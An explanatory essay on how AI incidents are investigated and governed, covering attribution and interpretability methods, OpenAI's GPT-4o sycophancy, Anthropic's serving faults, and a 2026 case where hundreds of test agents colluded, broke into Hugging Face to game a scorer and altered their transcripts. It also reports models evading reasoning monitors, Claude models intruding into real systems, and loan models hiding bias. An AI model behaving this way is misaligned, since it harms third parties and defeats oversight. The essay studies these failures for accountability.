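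Checking that a repair works takes more runs than seeing the failure once. If a new instruction to the agent halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the investigator needs about 4,700 runs with the instruction and 4,700 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. She can save time by restarting the agent from the step just before the error, using the saved tool replies, but she will miss causes from earlier steps.

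The formula also assumes that the replay reproduces the original conditions. If the fault occurred only on one server and she uses another, she could run the agent thousands of times without seeing it.

### Which training examples mattered

Replays can show that the agent relied on the old form, but not why it used that form instead of the payroll service. It may have learned to do this in training. Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples that made an output more likely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class it as a white-box method, so the provider could use it but the lender usually couldn't.

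The best-known version, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on one output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so the method works with gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a given text:

influence of example z on output q = (gradient for q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for z)

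H describes the curvature of the training error around the model's final weights. The score is high if adjusting the weights to fit the example would also make the output more likely. H is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these scores against actual retraining. They trained each small language model twice, once on the full text and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full text got right and the other got wrong. For those questions, the removed sentences should have had the highest scores.

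Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for one construction ("there are few cars") contained that construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was 35% or less. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names.

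A high score may therefore point to a text on the right subject that didn't teach the model the fact. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once, although random variation in training can change the scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weight. To confirm a suspected cause, a provider has to change the data and retrain the model, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

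### What changed between versions

If the refusals began after an update, the simplest way to find out what the update changed is to run the saved cases through the old and new versions, if the provider kept both. This test finds only differences that affect those cases.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diff Mining* a way to search without knowing what to look for. They run a model and its fine-tuned version (one given further training) on ordinary web text. At each point they compare the scores the two models give to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and they list the tokens whose scores rise most often after fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. The method needs only the output scores, so a provider could let an outside investigator use it without handing over the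 weights.

In models with deliberately planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that an update was harmless. A list of tokens also suggests a subject, not a behaviour, and some of the tokens may reflect the format of the training documents. One group was almost entirely words in capitals from document headings.

Other methods compare the models' internal calculations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends one of these methods to models with different designs, and notes that earlier comparisons had helped explain how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a language model to describe how two models' answers differ worked about as well as a method that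 compares internal calculations. This approach needs only query access to the models. Whichever method she uses, the investigator still has to show that any difference it suggests affects loan decisions.

### Probes and circuits

An activation probe tests whether a model's internal state contains a particular piece of information. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. To build a probe, researchers record these numbers for many examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the label. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used probes that detected 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers in their tests, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats.

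A probe trained on staged lies may detect something that merely accompanies them. Information can also be present in a model without affecting its output. In the loan case, a probe might show that the agent's activations contained both income figures, but the investigator still wouldn't know which one caused the refusal. To find out, researchers alter the activations and see whether the decision changes.

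The internal evidence may also conflict with the model's decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a language model that approved or refused mortgages. The study allowed the model only two answers, so the gap between their scores measured its confidence, and compared prompts about Black and White applicants with similar credit scores. It reports bias in the model's internals even though the outputs looked fair. That would be a good reason to test the model further, but an applicant couldn't use it to prove that bias caused her refusal.

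Circuit tracing tries to identify the internal steps that lead from a prompt to an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding step for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This result is much better evidence that the model used the Texas step than a diagram of the steps alone.

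Lindsey and colleagues traced most of these steps in a substitute network trained to imitate the original, so some of what they found may be true only of the substitute. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A loan agent that reads a dozen documents and calls several tools does a far longer calculation than a model answering a question about Dallas.

### Written reasoning as evidence

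The same researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but the circuits showed a different method, in which one path estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. So when the loan agent's reasoning cites an income of €2,300, the investigator can't assume that the income caused the refusal.

Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced its answer, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions that influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time. The 2026 paper's own method is to insert errors into the reasoning and see whether they affect what follows. If the answer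 stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the altered step.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study with more favourable results, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study used only one kind of hint. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a problem by reading the reasoning. A model's written reasoning can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor.

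In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found such omissions in loan decisions. They gave seven language models up to 2,500 invented applications in pairs that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions. In the cases where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In its reasoning about one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 percentage points more often.

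The evidence is stronger for the whole set than for any one applicant, because each model answered each version only once and a single changed decision could be chance. A language model wrote the variations and may have altered more than the intended attribute, though Arcuschin and colleagues used a second check that removed 42% of the candidate attributes. An investigator could apply the method to one refusal by running both versions of the application through the model several hundred times.

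Newer models may make written reasoning less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

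OpenAI adds that most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the company's standard tests also showed a drop. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor could read its reasoning made it write much less, and some runs contained no reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every case in that test.

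The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release and could generally follow its raw reasoning, but found more phrases with unclear meaning than in earlier models. Customers may not even get a summary of the reasoning. In the institute's longest simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. An investigator can use written reasoning to decide what to test, but she should rely first on the tool calls and replies, preferably from logs that the agent couldn't edit.

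### OpenAI and GPT-4o's flattery

Two companies have described how they traced faults in widely used language models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

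OpenAI looked for the cause in its changes to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so ratings based on their clicks can reward flattery.

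OpenAI called this an early assessment. Training the model with and without each change would be a firmer test. Testing just the three changes to feedback, memory and newer data in every combination would require eight versions of the model, and OpenAI did not report training them.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the user results, a decision it later called wrong.

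No interpretable model could have performed GPT-4o's tasks. Engineers could read the list of training signals and knew they had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but they couldn't predict the model's behavior from the list. A direct test for flattery, such as showing the model a bad business plan and checking whether it praised the plan, would have been more useful.

### Anthropic's three faults

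Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 initially went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

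The last fault was the hardest to find. A shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the bug that had made it necessary.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Their reports began in early August but looked like ordinary complaints until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Engineers eventually reproduced the shortcut's fault in a short piece of code that failed on Google's specialised AI chips but gave the right result on ordinary processors.

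The tests missed the decline partly because their results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they couldn't always examine the failures users had seen.

Replay had limits here too. The routing fault occurred at a rate of 0.8%, so an investigator would need 373 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so hundreds of messages in one conversation might all miss it. The shortcut's fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the shortcut's fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

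A readable model would have made these faults easier to detect, but it wouldn't have prevented them, because they were in the software and servers around the model. If a faulty server miscalculated a scorecard, anyone could add up the points and see that the total was wrong. Most questions to Claude have many acceptable answers, so no one can tell from one poor answer whether the system is broken, and Anthropic had to develop more sensitive tests to distinguish working versions from faulty ones.

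## Who should investigate, with what access and powers

When OpenAI and Anthropic explained the faults in GPT-4o and Claude, readers had to take each company's word for what had happened. Each company controls its model and logs and employs the staff who understand them. An outside investigator needs either the company's permission or the legal power to demand information it would rather keep private.

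### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

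*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, whose main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

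OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions beforehand: which models took part; whether OpenAI intended to release them; what instructions the agents had; what they did, in what order, and what reasons they wrote down; whether they hid their actions; whether they worked together; and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question, which proved useful. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and agents given such tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

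The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show what the attackers did, but couldn't reliably show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board itself. Most were fragments of files, and together they made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.

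To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity because most had small gaps. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but it would have exposed a large omission. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records. Agents had altered parts of some transcripts. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out others.

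### What the investigators could not examine

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't run. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, and had said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible way to contain the harm, but it meant that nobody could restart an agent from the moment before it joined the attack, change one fact and see whether it still joined.

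The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. According to OpenAI, agents in training were already using message boards without permission in May, and its own systems were still compromised after 13 July, when the agreed period ended, but both matters were out of scope. The report can therefore explain a good deal about the agents but very little about the company. In the Tempe crash investigation, the findings about the company explained why nothing had stopped the car.

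The amount of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens each, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly a century to read them all. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran the other 5% of the agents in the incident. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

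Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the analysis agents lying, but aren't confident that they would have. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no person could have done the work in six days.

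In the next case, investigators could repeat the analysis with a model from another developer, preferably one they can run on the company's premises so that confidential transcripts stay there. They could also check a random sample of the claims by hand, rather than the ones that look doubtful. If 60 randomly chosen claims were all correct, investigators could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims were wrong.

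### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

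The proposal covers what the agents did and what caused it, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. The inquiry at OpenAI covered much of what the agents did but almost none of the causes.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Main model unavailable |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
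| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other conditions | Out of scope |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Check whether the planned repairs deal with the causes | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months | Six days |

METR also suggested retraining models without parts of their training data, to see which parts mattered. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can be worthwhile because it gets basic facts to the public sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was an investigation of this kind.

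### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also made changes to emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. Some critics concluded that such an inquiry should not be called independent. Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened his own investigation, complained to OpenAI about the "limited information" it had let outside auditors examine, as Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports.

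In their defence, the investigators published the terms, marked where they had paraphrased, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that they accepted the terms because METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and because a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

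That footnote is unusually candid, and it also supports the critics' case. An investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, whether or not they act on it. "Independent" seems a fair description of how the three researchers reached their answers, but OpenAI controlled the choice of questions and the supply of data, and had the final say over what the public could read.

The terms of a contract are a poor guide to how a company will use them. When METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" for a November METR report on how fast Anthropic's research is moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is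 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that this makes METR's work harder to check, although METR was free to reach its own conclusions.

### What a company can learn about itself

A company can run its own models, search its training data and question its staff without anyone's permission. Anthropic's inquiry into four of its own incidents shows how useful that access is. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

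In its first account, a week later, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic now thinks the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and it regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The evidence for the new account came partly from replaying the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5. Engineers restarted it from several points and edited what the model had seen. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody could do this experiment with OpenAI's main model. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, so full access doesn't guarantee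 an answer.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing records for an outsider had improved the company's own investigation before METR reported anything.

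METR's investigation of the four incidents has better terms than the one at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, it covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. METR's list of publications had no report on the incidents as of 23 November 2026, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November report on Anthropic's research is separate work.

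### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

A company that investigates itself usually decides what the authorities hear first. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time staff met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff planned to let officials see the dragging for themselves by playing the video. In some of the meetings a bad internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's vehicle regulator said it received the complete recording ten days later. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run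 cars without a driver.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that employees had meant to mislead anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

The regulator could take Cruise's cars off the road, but for ten days it still relied on an account that was missing the worst part. A duty to report an incident is therefore weak unless the company must also hand over the original records. If Cruise had been required to submit the whole video with its first report, the bad connection and the staff's silence would not have mattered much.

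### A board with legal powers

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, is the usual model for a public board. In the 1970s Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation so it could criticise the department's agencies. The president nominates its five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its investigators can inspect an accident site, take evidence, and compel people to produce documents and testify.

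Investigators also need help from the companies they investigate, because nobody else knows the machine as well. Under the NTSB's party system, an aircraft maker can contribute engineers to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers, and only the board decides on the probable cause. The NTSB can remove a company that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for releasing information before the investigators had checked it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company could end the investigators' access, and the investigators had no power over the company.

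No American agency does this for AI. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no government body has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the intrusion. As far as they know, everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. That is true only of OpenAI's side, since Hugging Face analysed its own records and counted about 17,600 automated actions. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with specialists such as METR, which could then contribute its expertise without depending on an invitation.

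Congress and the courts can also demand evidence, but neither is set up to find technical causes. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September that ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A Senate committee can subpoena a witness who declines, but senators can't read a thousand long transcripts. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with regulation in mind, which would cover much of what the inquiry at OpenAI left out.

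A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents relevant to the claim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Even a strong suit may produce no public findings, because the parties can settle first, as Uber and some of Elaine Herzberg's relatives did.

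### How well aviation transfers

AI incidents can be harder to notice than air crashes. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not know until Anthropic told them. A board for AI would hear of many incidents only if companies looked for them and reported what they found. Crash investigators can recover a recorder from the wreckage, but most of the evidence about an agent is on computers run by the company under investigation. The board would therefore need the power to order a company to preserve its records and models immediately, and to inspect them on the premises.

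A long investigation of a language model can still be useful, even if the model is obsolete before it ends. This is a greater risk than with aircraft, whose designs stay in service for decades. The NTSB took 20 months over the Tempe crash, and a language model may be obsolete well before then. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within weeks and can issue urgent recommendations before it has finished. A slow investigation can also produce lessons that apply to later models, such as that impossible test tasks encourage cheating.

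Legal powers are most useful for questions that people can already answer, such as who knew about the message boards in May, what the monitoring showed, and why the tests kept running. They can't reveal what nobody knows, and Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training even with access to every record and model. Aviation investigators, by contrast, can rely on well-understood physics.

The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations. In aviation, it sends them to a regulator that can ground aircraft or order changes to every plane of a type. The United States has no equivalent regulator for advanced AI, so an AI investigation board would send its recommendations mostly to the companies themselves. Publicity might still persuade some of them to act. Such a board would be worth having even without a regulator, but it would probably achieve less than the NTSB.

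Most AI failures would be too small for a national board. If a lender's agent misreads payslips, the lender's own staff can investigate, provided the people leading the investigation didn't build or buy the agent and the lender's regulator can examine their work. They need little power over outside companies if the model is a scorecard, but if it is a language model rented from a provider, they may depend on the provider's records.

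### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. The provider must do so once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone may have died because of the system, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The initial report can be incomplete.

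The provider then investigates its own system and cooperates with the authorities. Until it has informed them, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This sensible rule would prohibit a lender's supplier from quietly repairing the agent before telling anyone. But like the Act's logging duties, Article 73 won't apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

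Article 73 concerns systems on the EU market, so it doesn't fit well with agents under test inside a developer's own systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. But EU rules don't require an outside investigation, or that developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

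California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, which the law's definitions may explain. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

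The remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusion arguably came close, but where agents in the transcripts discussed manipulating records, Wijk and colleagues found that they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The link to a catastrophe would also be hard to prove. About 700 agents could therefore attack another company without triggering California's reporting duty.

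Nothing at the federal level fills the gap. The ten practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October are voluntary, and so is the safety pledge that AI companies made at the White House in September. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge's "morally binding" status because a company could decide it was no longer morally bound.

### What GovAI would change

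GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face case shows why most of them are needed. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where this intrusion began. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, so that outsiders wouldn't need an invitation, and specify which data developers must preserve.

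It also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A company that doesn't recognise its own agent can't report it, even if the law requires it to. The other two recommendations are to try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and to make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons.

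Near-miss reports could overwhelm a small agency unless the law defines near misses narrowly. In Anthropic's large search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and only four incidents of that severity emerged. A duty to report every automated flag would be useless. Limiting the duty to confirmed cases in which an agent got past a boundary its developer had set would produce far fewer reports. It would still have covered the message board before anyone attacked Hugging Face, provided OpenAI had recognised what the agents were doing.

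"Sufficiently serious" needs a definition as well. If officials decide case by case which incidents deserve an independent investigation, companies will have a strong incentive to argue that theirs don't. The law could instead list triggers in advance, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

### Safe harbour

Since the 1970s, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the scheme instead of the aviation regulator because it has no power to punish pilots, so they have less reason to fear reporting to it.

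Removing names won't protect an AI company in the same way. Only a handful of developers could have had 700 agents attack another firm, and anyone in the industry could guess whose agents they were. The law would have to provide the protection. A regulator could, for example, promise not to fine a company for a fault it reported promptly and fully, but give no protection to a company that hid part of what happened, as Cruise did.

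Hawley would rather move towards liability, and told the hearing that AI developers should pay for the damage they cause, as other manufacturers do. Fear of lawsuits can make a company more careful before an incident but less open after one. The law can encourage both care and openness if it protects the act of reporting but not the underlying facts. The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits works roughly this way, since people suing over a crash can still use much of the factual material that investigators collect. Similarly, Hugging Face could recover its losses from OpenAI even if the regulator agreed not to add a fine for an incident the company had reported candidly.

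### Publishing findings and checking repairs

METR's president told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). SB 53 meets that need only partly, because it exempts incident reports from California's public records law and has the state publish anonymised summaries. Full publication would sometimes be harmful, because a detailed account of an intrusion could help the next attacker and transcripts may contain personal information.

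To protect its most sensitive recordings, the NTSB doesn't release the sound from a cockpit voice recorder, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly keep the full transcripts private, publish the parts that support its findings, and give a reason for each omission. Most importantly, the board could make the final decision after hearing the company's objections, whereas OpenAI made the final decision about its own secrets.

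Someone also needs to follow up on recommendations. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to an NTSB recommendation and must give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB publishes the replies and keeps each recommendation open until the agency is satisfied or gives up. The Hugging Face intrusion has no comparable follow-up, since OpenAI's planned repairs were outside the investigators' scope.

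OpenAI has since allowed a narrower check. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Such a test gives better evidence about a safeguard than a written promise to improve it. METR can't repeat the test unless OpenAI invites it back, but Congress could give a public board the power to require OpenAI to fix the weaknesses and submit to another test.
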